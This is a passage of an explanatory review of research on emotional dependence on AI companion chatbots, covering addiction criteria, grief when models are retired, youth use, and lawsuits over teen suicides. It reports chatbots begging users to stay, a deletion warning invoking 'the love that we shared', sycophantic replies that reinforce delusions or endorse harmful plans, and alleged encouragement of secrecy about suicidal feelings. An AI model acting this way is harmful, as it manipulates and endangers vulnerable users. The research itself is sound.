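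De Freitas adds that people have an urge to look after someone who seems distressed. A chatbot that begs its user to stay appeals to this urge, so leaving can feel like abandoning someone as well as losing a source of comfort. His team's experiment gives this idea little support so far. The chatbot's claim that it existed only for the user was the least effective tactic, and guilt did not explain why people stayed. Guilt might matter more in an established relationship than in the experiment's single 15-minute conversation.

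Other psychologists doubt that these bonds are attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful connections but not enough evidence of true psychological attachment. The fourth sign, that a chatbot makes someone braver in the rest of their life, is the hardest to establish because researchers have to follow people outside the chat. Sadness without a chatbot is fairly easy to measure. De Freitas also considers the evidence for the fourth sign the weakest.

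### Why loneliness may raise the risk

Lonely people tend to turn to chatbots more, as in the year-long study that Hedrih describes, but using a chatbot more doesn't necessarily mean depending on it.

Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, measured dependence in a survey of 666 adults in China, most of whom used companion apps. They also asked how well talking to the AI met people's needs for connection, free expression and a sense of competence. The better it met these needs, the more dependent people tended to be, and this link was stronger among lonelier people (β of about 0.41, versus 0.23 among less lonely people). Lonelier people may find the AI harder to give up if nobody else meets those needs.

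Loneliness by itself was not significantly linked to dependence once the researchers accounted for need satisfaction and how human the AI seemed. The strengthening effect was also smaller and no longer statistically significant among the 583 people who mainly used one of five companion apps, the group where one would most expect to find it. In the full sample, people who worried about being abandoned showed a similar pattern to lonely people, so insecurity about relationships may also matter.

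The survey can't show what came first. Its measures also overlap, because the dependence scale included feeling that the AI "really understands me", which is close to having a need met. Loneliness is a plausible risk factor, but the evidence that it makes people dependent on chatbots is weaker than the evidence that it leads people to use them.

### Why single conversations are a poor guide

Developers usually train chatbots on preferences collected from single conversations. The British trial shows how this could favour relationship-seeking behaviour even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer is choosing between a warm version and a cold one. After one conversation, people find the warm version 11 points more engaging, so the developer releases it. The test doesn't cover the fourth week, when most of that lead has disappeared and users are sadder about losing access.

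Kirk and Summerfield argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that developers should balance how people feel now against their long-term independence and their relationships with others. Longer tests would help, but asking people a month later how much they like a chatbot would not be enough. The warmer versions were still four points ahead at the twentieth session, so they would have scored higher on that test too. To avoid encouraging dependence, developers would also have to measure how people feel when they can't use the chatbot, and whether using it has done them any good.

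## Can reliance on AI for company be an addiction?

Some people describe chatbot use that would meet the usual criteria for a behavioural addiction, but nobody has established how many people do. Relying on a chatbot for company isn't enough to meet the criteria, nor is grieving when it disappears. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists any kind of AI use as a disorder.

### What an addiction requires

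A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, rather than a substance. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) explains that the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, includes gambling and gaming disorders. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, includes gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research.

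ICD-11's definition of gaming disorder is a reasonable model for chatbot addiction. It applies when a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily tasks, and continues despite harm. The pattern must also seriously impair the person's life, usually for about a year. The definition sensibly sets no number of hours. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot equally often when one enjoys it casually and the other needs it to manage distress.

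The following three users are invented. Adam talks to ChatGPT for an hour every evening, sees his friends, does his job well and doesn't mind missing a week on holiday. Priya talks to a Character.AI character until three in the morning and tells her husband she is working. Over the past year she has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it each time, and her boss has warned her about missed deadlines. Leo talked to a companion chatbot for twenty minutes a day until the company closed the service, and a month later he still cries about it.

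| Criterion | Adam | Priya | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No | Yes, she has tried to stop and failed | No sign of it |
| Priority over other activities | No | Yes, over sleep and work | No |
| Continuing despite harm | No harm | Yes | No harm while he used it |
| Serious impairment | No | Yes | Perhaps now, but from the loss |

Only Priya fits. Her failed attempts to stop are a stronger sign than her secrecy, because people also hide habits that merely embarrass them. But the chatbot may not be her main problem. Vasiliu warns that diagnoses of problematic internet use often fail to distinguish a separate disorder from a symptom of anxiety, depression or trauma. If depression keeps Priya awake, and she talks to the character because she is awake, deleting the app won't cure her insomnia.

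### What the questionnaires measure

Vasiliu counts at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use or dependence on AI. Researchers based most of them on scales for older technologies. The 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows the DSM criteria for internet gaming disorder, and the Generative AI Addiction Scale is based on a questionnaire about the Chinese social media app WeChat. An eight-item scale of chatbot dependence includes the statement "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable". *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies, reports that one study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

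Dagnino and colleagues' main criticism is that many scales add together things that should be measured separately. They give these items from a single questionnaire as an example:

| Item | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|
| "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | Compulsion |
| "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" | Emotional attachment |
| "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | Practical reliance |

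Suppose people rate each statement from 1 to 5. Adam might answer 1, 5 and 5, while Priya answers 5, 5 and 1. Both score 11, although only Priya has trouble stopping.

The names of the scales can also mislead. Of the eight studies in the review that examined emotional dependence, five measured it with addiction-style questions. A study may therefore report that lonely people are more emotionally dependent when it measured how often they use a chatbot or whether they can stop. More than half of the 37 studies sampled university students, who may rely on ChatGPT mainly for coursework.

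*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 36 articles on AI dependence but no scale that researchers had checked against clinical assessments. Without such a check, the reasoning can be circular. If researchers take a gaming questionnaire and replace "gaming" with "ChatGPT", high scores will look like addiction because the questions came from a theory of addiction. Vasiliu raises the same problem.

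### Why there is no reliable prevalence figure

A percentage of "addicted" users depends on the score at which researchers draw the line. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* proposes a cut-off of 40 on a scale where 241 students scored between 16 and 80. To support it, the researchers had software divide the students into two clusters, which had average scores of 31.83 and 52.64. The midpoint, 42.24, was close to 40. Since the average for all the students was 38.05, it is possible to work out how many were in the higher cluster:

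(38.05 − 31.83) ÷ (52.64 − 31.83) ≈ 30%

But when set to produce two clusters, this method will divide almost any set of scores, so it would produce a "high" group even among people with no disorder. The average student also scored only two points below the cut-off, so small changes to the questions or the cut-off could move many people across it.

*Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* presents another questionnaire, for academic researchers, which labels the top quarter of scores "high". About 25% of the original sample therefore had to score high, however healthy they were, and the paper states that a high score is not a diagnosis. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% had "light to moderate" dependence. Without the scores that defined "light", the 76% can't be read as a rate of addiction either.

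A better approach would be for clinicians to interview a broad sample of users without knowing their scores, and judge who has lost control of their use and suffered serious harm. Researchers could then see which score, if any, separates those people from everyone else.

### The case for calling it an addiction

The best descriptions of compulsive use come from people who say they are addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by such people in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. One person reinstalled the app every time they deleted it, had lost interest in their hobbies and found that only the chats relieved their stress. This account closely resembles Priya's case.

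Shen and colleagues identified three main patterns. In the most common, with 125 cases, people were absorbed in role-play and invented worlds. In another 86 cases, people were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13, they couldn't stop asking a chatbot questions. The researchers think chatbots are unusually hard to resist because users get almost exactly what they ask for with very little effort. A lonely person can design an ideal partner, and someone who daydreams too much can make the daydream interactive.

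Of the 334 accounts, 197 mentioned symptoms. Of those 197, 55% described the chatbot dominating the writer's thoughts or behaviour, 32% described it interfering with other tasks, 23% described failed attempts to cut down, and 19% described feeling bad when unable to use it. These percentages can't show how common the symptoms are among chatbot users, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. The true percentages among the people who wrote the posts may also be higher, since nobody asked them about each symptom.

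Some experimental evidence also suggests that AI can be strongly rewarding. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of young adults in Bogotá in which AI tools were, under certain conditions, more reinforcing than money. But people value many harmless things more than a small payment, so this evidence supports only part of the case for addiction.

### The case against, and the replies

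Critics whom Vasiliu cites see "ChatGPT addiction" as another moral panic about a new technology. They argue that researchers have not convincingly shown impaired control, distress or harm to people's daily lives. Past panics are a good reason to be sceptical of alarming percentages, but they don't show whether a particular person has a problem. People also dismissed worries about video games, and ICD-11 now includes gaming disorder, although experts still argue about it. Shen and colleagues reply that the Reddit posts they studied describe the kind of harm the critics say is missing. The posts are evidence that such harm exists, but nobody has verified them or assessed the people who wrote them.

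Another objection is that the label turns ordinary attachment into an illness. Dagnino and colleagues point out that people have long relied on calculators and search engines without anyone calling them addicts, and Diel and colleagues note that users can benefit from a bond with a chatbot. This objection is strong against the questionnaires, on which someone like Adam would score high, but weak against a diagnosis that requires loss of control and serious impairment, because Adam wouldn't qualify.

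Compulsive use may also be a way of coping with another problem. In a study of 3,843 Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The finding may not apply to adults, and a habit that begins as relief can still become a problem itself, as drinking sometimes does. Still, the study suggests that treatment should address the distress as well as the chatbot use.

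The word "AI" is also broad. *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* points out that AI is built into products from phones to social media, and questions terms such as "ChatGPT addiction". Someone who can't stop romantic role-play and someone who can't write an email without help have different problems, even if both use ChatGPT.

Dagnino and colleagues add that the addiction model can lead people to overlook problems as well as exaggerate them. Its criteria come from activities such as gambling, which don't comfort people the way a chatbot can. A user could gradually come to prefer a chatbot to all their friends without ever trying and failing to stop. That might be a serious loss, but it would be very different from Priya's situation. The addiction label seems reasonable for cases like hers, but unhelpful for reliance on AI in general.

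### When a companion disappears

People's distress when a company changes or removes a chatbot may seem like good evidence of addiction. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. The companions still worked, but users described grief, anger and a sense that their partner had become someone else. Vasiliu considers these reactions similar to withdrawal. When the company behind another app, Soulmate, gave about a week's notice that the app would close, 58 users told a researcher about the loss. Most found it emotionally complex, many compared it to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

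The largest public reaction was to the loss of GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and retired it in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who wrote of their companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning". But other users in the same paper complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly, so not all the anger came from attachment.

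In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern across many such events. They listed 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, from complete shutdowns to limits on chat history. For 19 of these disruptions, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify the emotions in each post, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for changes unrelated to the companions.

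After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds of it expressing stress by about 6%. The odds of a post expressing suicidal feelings rose by 11.5%, but the plausible range runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 10 posts in 1,000 had expressed suicidal feelings before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 11 in 1,000.

Changes that took away something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic conversation, were more strongly associated with distress than milder changes. The odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more after these changes, with a plausible range of 10% to 91%. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations. The rise in stress tended to fade over the following two weeks.

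These results describe what people wrote in forums, not their mental health. The people who post there are probably more attached than most users, and upset users may have posted more after a change. The software used to analyze the posts relied on word patterns, so it may have misread some posts about a company "killing" a companion. Do and colleagues also selected many of the events partly because users had complained about them, which makes the average disruption look worse than that caused by a typical software update.

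### Withdrawal or grief?

Withdrawal is the distress of being unable to do something one has become dependent on, whereas grief is a response to losing someone or something in particular. Both can involve crying, poor sleep and a strong wish to have the chatbot back. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* considers both possible when an AI support service ends, and notes that distress may simply be an expected response to losing help suddenly. Some observations could help tell them apart:

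| Question | Suggests withdrawal | Suggests grief |
|---|---|---|
| Could the person control their use before the loss? | No | Yes |
| Does another equally warm chatbot bring relief? | Mostly | Not much |
| What does the person miss? | The activity | That particular companion |

The GPT-4o protests look more like grief by this test. A smoker who runs out of a favourite brand can get nicotine from another, but many GPT-4o users still mourned the old model even though they could talk to GPT-5 for as long as before. Replika is harder to judge because the company removed the role-play, so users could have been missing that, their partner or both. Soulmate users who rebuilt their companions elsewhere might have wanted those companions back or just wanted to keep chatting.

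The most useful evidence would be records, made before the service closed, of who was struggling to control their use. Researchers could then see whether those people suffered most when it closed. Participants in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues felt sad when their conversations ended, but we can't use their sadness to test this, because the researchers set how often everyone talked.

The reaction can be serious even if it is called grief. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes it as disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that other people don't recognise as legitimate. Leo's friends would probably comfort him after a breakup, but they might laugh if he told them he was mourning an app. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) found only 14 studies of dependency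 and grief after a companion AI had changed or disappeared.

### Delusions and suicidal crises

Some adults have developed delusions or become suicidal during intense chatbot use. These crises differ from addiction, since someone could develop a delusion within weeks and have no trouble giving up the chatbot. In one published case, a woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot.

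One proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which a user mentions a suspicion, a sycophantic chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the user returns with a stronger version. Late-night conversations could add to the danger, because lost sleep is a risk factor for psychosis. Diel and colleagues found one study that tested part of this idea with simulated users. The chatbots reinforced delusional beliefs to varying degrees, and were more likely to do so when the user only hinted at them. The study could not show how such replies affect real people.

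The other six articles on psychosis in that review were conceptual. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* likewise describes the most direct evidence as case reports and theory. A case report can show what the chatbot wrote and that a crisis followed heavy use, but not whether the crisis would have happened anyway. People in the early stages of psychosis often search online for explanations for their experiences, and many would now ask a chatbot. Heavy use could therefore be an early sign of the illness, a cause of it, or something that makes it worse.

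Case reports also can't show how often this happens. Diel and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts. Those people may have been in distress before they used ChatGPT, and some may have found help there. Lawsuits allege that chatbots encouraged suicides, including those of minors, but allegations don't establish that this happened. The evidence justifies caution with anyone who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide, but it can't show how large the risk is for an ordinary user.

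Researchers could compare the chat histories of people who had a first psychotic episode with those of similar people who didn't. The message dates would help show whether the delusions or the heavy use came first.

### Stopping or cutting down

Vasiliu found no properly tested treatment for problematic chatbot use. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, is a plausible choice because therapists already use it for other behavioural addictions. Many people seem to stop without treatment. Most participants in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial stopped chatting after the trial ended, and most people who agreed to avoid AI for two weeks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment managed it. But neither study focused on people who had already tried to stop and failed.

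Shen and colleagues found 79 Reddit entries that rated a way of cutting down on chatbot use. Trying to break the habit, often by deleting the app, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Replacing the chatbot with a similar activity seemed to work better for people absorbed in role-play. In 18 of 19 entries, they found it helpful to write stories, draw, play games or take up another hobby.

In seven posts by chatbot users, spending more time with people helped all four who were attached to a chatbot as a companion, but none of the three who mainly used it for role-play. That makes sense if the two groups used chatbots to meet different needs, but seven posts are far too few to base treatment on. People who succeed may also be more likely to recommend their method.

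Products can make quitting harder. Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user found this warning manipulative, and it could discourage someone who had finally decided to leave.

Quitting completely may not always be necessary. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and ruled out romantic conversation. He gradually improved over the next ten days. A single case can't show that the change caused the improvement, and ten days is too short to rule out a relapse.

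## What does it do to children, teenagers and young adults?

About one in eight US teenagers has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Lonely and unhappy young people do this more than others, but it isn't clear how much of their loneliness the chatbots cause, if any. The main randomised trials that measured loneliness and dependence recruited adults, so claims about under-18s rest mostly on one-time surveys, theories about adolescence and a small number of deaths that led to lawsuits.

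### What the surveys mean by "companion"

The one-in-eight figure comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. In autumn 2025, 64% of them used chatbots, mostly to look things up, do schoolwork or have fun. Fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). The questions didn't use the word "companion", so respondents didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT counts as one. When Pew asked adults a similar question a few months later, 20% of those under 30 said yes, so teenagers may use chatbots this way less than young adults do.

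*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation that advises families on technology, gives a much higher figure of 72%. Gülen (2025), in *72% of US teens are now using AI companions*, explains that the survey asked 1,060 teenagers about chatbots meant for personal conversation, not AI used mainly for schoolwork, making images or answering simple questions. Yet 72% is more than the 64% who told Pew a few months later that they used any chatbot. Some teenagers probably counted ordinary use of ChatGPT, and the 72% also includes anyone who had tried a companion only once.

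The same survey's figures for particular uses are more believable. It found that 33% of teenagers had used companions for social interaction. The Post Millennial lists the purposes as practising conversation (18%), emotional support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) and romance or flirting (8%), and describes them as shares "of that 33 percent". That can't be right, because they add up to only 59%, so many of the teenagers who used companions socially would have had none of these purposes. The figures are probably shares of all the teenagers, which would make the 12% for emotional support the same as Pew's figure.

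The largest survey, which Gallup ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covers people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. It gives the sample as more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper article, gives 15,925. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion also had a close friend.

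Someone could "use AI as a companion" for a single evening, so the phrase is looser than "having an AI companion". Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and medium was the most common rating in most countries. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, with a similar result. Such international averages are a poor guide to the United States, Canada or Britain, where only 20% of the young people in Gallup's survey used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

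*How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,850 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, all of whom had used a chatbot. In the United States, 30% said they often or almost always used chatbots to socialise. If 64% of US teenagers use chatbots, that would be:

0.30 × 0.64 ≈ 19% of all US teenagers

This is more than the 16% who told Pew they had ever had a casual conversation with one. Pew designed its sample to represent all US teenagers who live with their parents, which is a reason to prefer its figure. But Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents, which may have made some of them less candid.

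In the American part of the survey, boys used chatbots more than girls did to socialise, role-play and express emotions, and 46% of boys saw a chatbot as a potential friend, compared with 33% of girls. This may be because boys have fewer people they feel able to talk to about their feelings.

### Children under 13

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It defined AI broadly, including chatbots, image generators and summaries in search results. The report gives the share of AI users who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. Readers can use this to estimate the share of all children who had done so.

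| Age | Use any AI | AI users who have discussed feelings or problems with it | Share of all children (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 81% | 29% | 23% |
| 13–15 | 89% | 39% | 35% |
| 16–17 | 92% | 48% | 44% |

The figures for teenagers are about three times Pew's 12%, probably because children were asked how often they discussed feelings or problems with AI and could answer "less than once a month". Only 13% of the AI users, or about 11% of all the children, did so at least once a week.

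Another Common Sense Media survey, reported in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the share was nearly three-quarters by age 13. But these figures don't show how many children treat AI as a friend, because "chatbot or companion" covers a child who asks Gemini about volcanoes as well as one who talks to a character every night.

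### Why age might matter

Suppose 14-year-old Maya is hurt to hear that her best friend is tired of listening to her talk about herself. She could sulk, complain to someone else or apologise, and whatever she does, she will find out how her friend reacts. If she tells a companion chatbot instead, it will probably comfort her, and it won't get bored with her or need an apology.

Unlike most adults who do this, Maya hasn't been through many such quarrels. The main argument for treating teenagers differently is that chatbots could replace experiences they still need. Much of that argument comes from research on adolescents that didn't involve AI.

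| Concern | Borrowed from older research | Tested on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict and rejection | Teenagers learn to make up by quarrelling with friends | In adults: approving chatbots left people less willing to make up than critical ones |
| Identity | Teenagers try out ways of being and learn from how others react | Very little |
| Impulse control | The pull of rewards grows early in adolescence, while self-control matures into the twenties | Surveys only: younger people report more compulsive use |
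| First romances | Teenagers learn about closeness, consent and breakups from each other | Surveys of how many do it, but little on the effects |
| Judging the machine | Children readily attribute feelings to objects that respond to them | One experiment on which chatbots young adolescents prefer |

The results for adults may not carry over to teenagers. A chatbot's approval could affect Maya more than it would affect Ruth, because Maya has less experience to weigh it against. It could also affect her less, because she will see her friend at school on Monday regardless of the chatbot's answer, whereas an adult can avoid somebody for months.

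The evidence on impulse control is also less direct than it looks. Dagnino and colleagues found that being younger and being male were risk factors for addiction-like use of AI. But many of those studies sampled university students, so "younger" may often mean 19 rather than 23, which makes the finding weak evidence about 12-year-olds.

In the experiment in the last row, Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. They compared a chatbot that spoke like a caring friend with one that was open about being a machine. More of the adolescents preferred the friendly chatbot, and they felt closer to it and trusted it more, although they found both about equally helpful. Parents were more likely to prefer the one that was open about being a machine. Adolescents who preferred the friendly chatbot tended to have poorer relationships with family and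 friends and to be more stressed and anxious.

The experiment shows that a chatbot's manner affects how young adolescents see it, much as it affected adults in the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots. The experiment can't show what months of use would do. The link with stress and poor relationships is only a correlation, but it suggests that the adolescents most attracted to a friend-like chatbot may be those with the least support elsewhere.

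Younger teenagers also seem to trust chatbots more than older ones do. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, half of teenagers distrusted advice from AI companions, but 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust it, according to The Express Tribune (2025). In the 2026 survey of children aged 9 to 17, 40% believed that AI is responsible for what it says. A child who believes that may expect a chatbot to have checked its advice as a teacher would.

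### Does AI crowd out friends?

In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 80% of AI companion users spent more time with real friends than with AI, and two-thirds found talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* quotes the organization's chief executive, James Steyer, describing "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines", but the survey's results do not support so strong a claim.

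Those figures don't rule out displacement, because someone can spend more time with friends than with AI and still see friends less than before. About 31% also found AI conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, and a third had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Gill (2025), in *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, points out that many boys and young men already keep up their friendships largely through late-night messages and online games. For them, an hour with a chatbot might replace an hour of chatting online rather than time with friends in person. Gallup's survey suggests that losing the online time might matter less. Young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, but the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference.

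The same survey found that people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether AI was supplementing or replacing these people's relationships. To find out, researchers could adapt the experiment in which adult ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks. They could randomly assign teenagers who already use chatbots, and whose parents agree, to a long or short break and ask them to record whom they spent time with. This would be easier to justify than asking children to start using an AI companion.

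### Which comes first, the distress or the chatbot?

Children who use AI more tend to be lonelier. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI.

These are simple comparisons between groups, and age could explain part of the difference. Daily use was nearly twice as common at 16 or 17 as at 9 to 12 (30% compared with 17%). If older teenagers are also less happy than younger children, daily users would be less happy on average even if AI had no effect. The survey also counted every use of AI, including homework, so the figures cover more than use for company or support.

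The link with loneliness is stronger for emotional uses. Of AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes, 45% had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. A study of 1,599 Danish high-school students by Arthur Herbener and Malene Damholdt found that the small minority who turned to chatbots for emotional support were lonelier, and felt less supported by other people, than students who didn't use chatbots. Both studies questioned people only once, so neither can show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

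In the Chinese study of adolescents mentioned earlier, distress predicted later dependence on AI but not the reverse, which suggests that the distress comes first. Huang and colleagues surveyed the adolescents twice, and the share they classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents with more mental health problems were more likely to use AI to escape from their troubles or for social contact, and these motives helped explain the later dependence. Using AI for entertainment or practical tasks did not help explain it.

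This is useful evidence against the claim that AI dependence is a major cause of teenage depression, but it isn't decisive. With only two surveys, researchers can't easily separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. The year-long study of adults described earlier found some sign that chatbot use and isolation increased each other, and longer studies may find the same in adolescents.

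Other forms of distress may matter more than loneliness. KEYT, an American television station, reports that, in one study, the number of friends young people had, and even how lonely they felt, barely predicted dependent use of AI. Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on the study, says that feeling like a burden to others predicted it much better, as did feeling unable to be oneself or having no one to turn to. A teenager with plenty of friends could feel all of these. If the finding holds up, asking whether a child has friends would be a poor way to identify those at risk.

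The randomised trial with first-semester students provides no evidence that the chatbot harms young adults. It also gives little reason to expect a lasting benefit, because the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary.

### What young people say they gain

Privacy is an obvious attraction. About three-quarters of the American and French teenagers in the survey by Bickham and colleagues described a chatbot they often used as non-judgmental. A chatbot also can't be burdened, which might appeal to the young people Rajesh describes. It will answer at two in the morning, when Maya would hesitate to wake her mother. We can't tell from these surveys whether getting an answer at that hour is better for her than sleeping.

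In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40% of children who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it. The share was 47% among those who found it hard to make friends and 37% among those who didn't find it hard at all. One child told the researchers, "Sometimes we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever." Adults who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it, and a shy teenager might benefit in the same way. But a teenager could also keep practising with a chatbot and put off talking to anyone.

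Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a national survey in which 18% of US teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support". Most young people seem to use AI in addition to getting help from other people. In Bickham and colleagues' survey, more than half of the teenagers in each country had also asked parents or peers about the topics they consulted AI on, and 59% of those in the United States and Brazil said AI's advice helped them make informed decisions. The 59% figure reflects the teenagers' own opinion of the advice, and sycophantic answers can also feel helpful.

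When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% named a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Most children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower would also go to a person first, but 16% would turn to a chatbot, compared with 2% of the happiest group.

A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI agreed that it sometimes understood them better than most people do. Common Sense Media counts this answer as a sign of dependency. That seems too strict, because the answer could also be accurate for a child whose family doesn't listen. Taking away the chatbot would not give such a child the better relationships with people that they may need.

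### How chatbots answer teenagers in distress

Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends partly on what a chatbot writes when a child is in trouble. In 2025 the psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten chatbots, including companions and products offering therapy, by posing as troubled teenagers. He used three invented cases, in each of which the teenager proposed two bad ideas. Across all the chatbots, that made:

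10 chatbots × 3 cases × 2 ideas = 60 chances to object

The chatbots supported the bad idea 19 times, or in 32% of cases. All ten opposed a boy's wish to try cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. A list of forbidden subjects would cover cocaine, but recognising that a month alone is bad for a depressed teenager takes judgement, and a chatbot inclined to agree with the user is likely to get this wrong.

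In another 2025 study, Ryan Brewster and colleagues gave 25 chatbots simulated emergencies in which an adolescent mentioned suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time, compared with about 22% for companion chatbots, which may stay in character when they should direct the child to help. Even the general-purpose assistants are a poor substitute for a crisis line, because they failed in about one case out of six.

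Both tests used short, scripted conversations, and companies have changed their products since. Real conversations may go on for months, and a chatbot that responds well to the first mention of suicide may respond worse later. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Short tests may make chatbots look safer than they are for the children who use them most.

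In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 39% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support. Among those who also felt lonely, it was 48%. Many of the children may have been talking about an ordinary bad day, so these figures don't measure how well chatbots respond to children who need that support. Common Sense Media nevertheless rates the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support as an "unacceptable risk" for teenagers.

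Parents and teachers often don't find out when something goes wrong. In the same survey, 17% of children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her complaint alleges that a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had romantic and sexual conversations with him, that he withdrew from other people, and that the product failed to respond properly when he wrote about suicide.

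In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. The companies had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the case, but the judge declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. No court had decided by then whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

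Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023. Her family's lawsuit alleges that she told a Character.AI character about her suicidal thoughts and that it didn't direct her to help.

The best-known case against OpenAI involves ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to the lawsuit his parents filed that August, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that it discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

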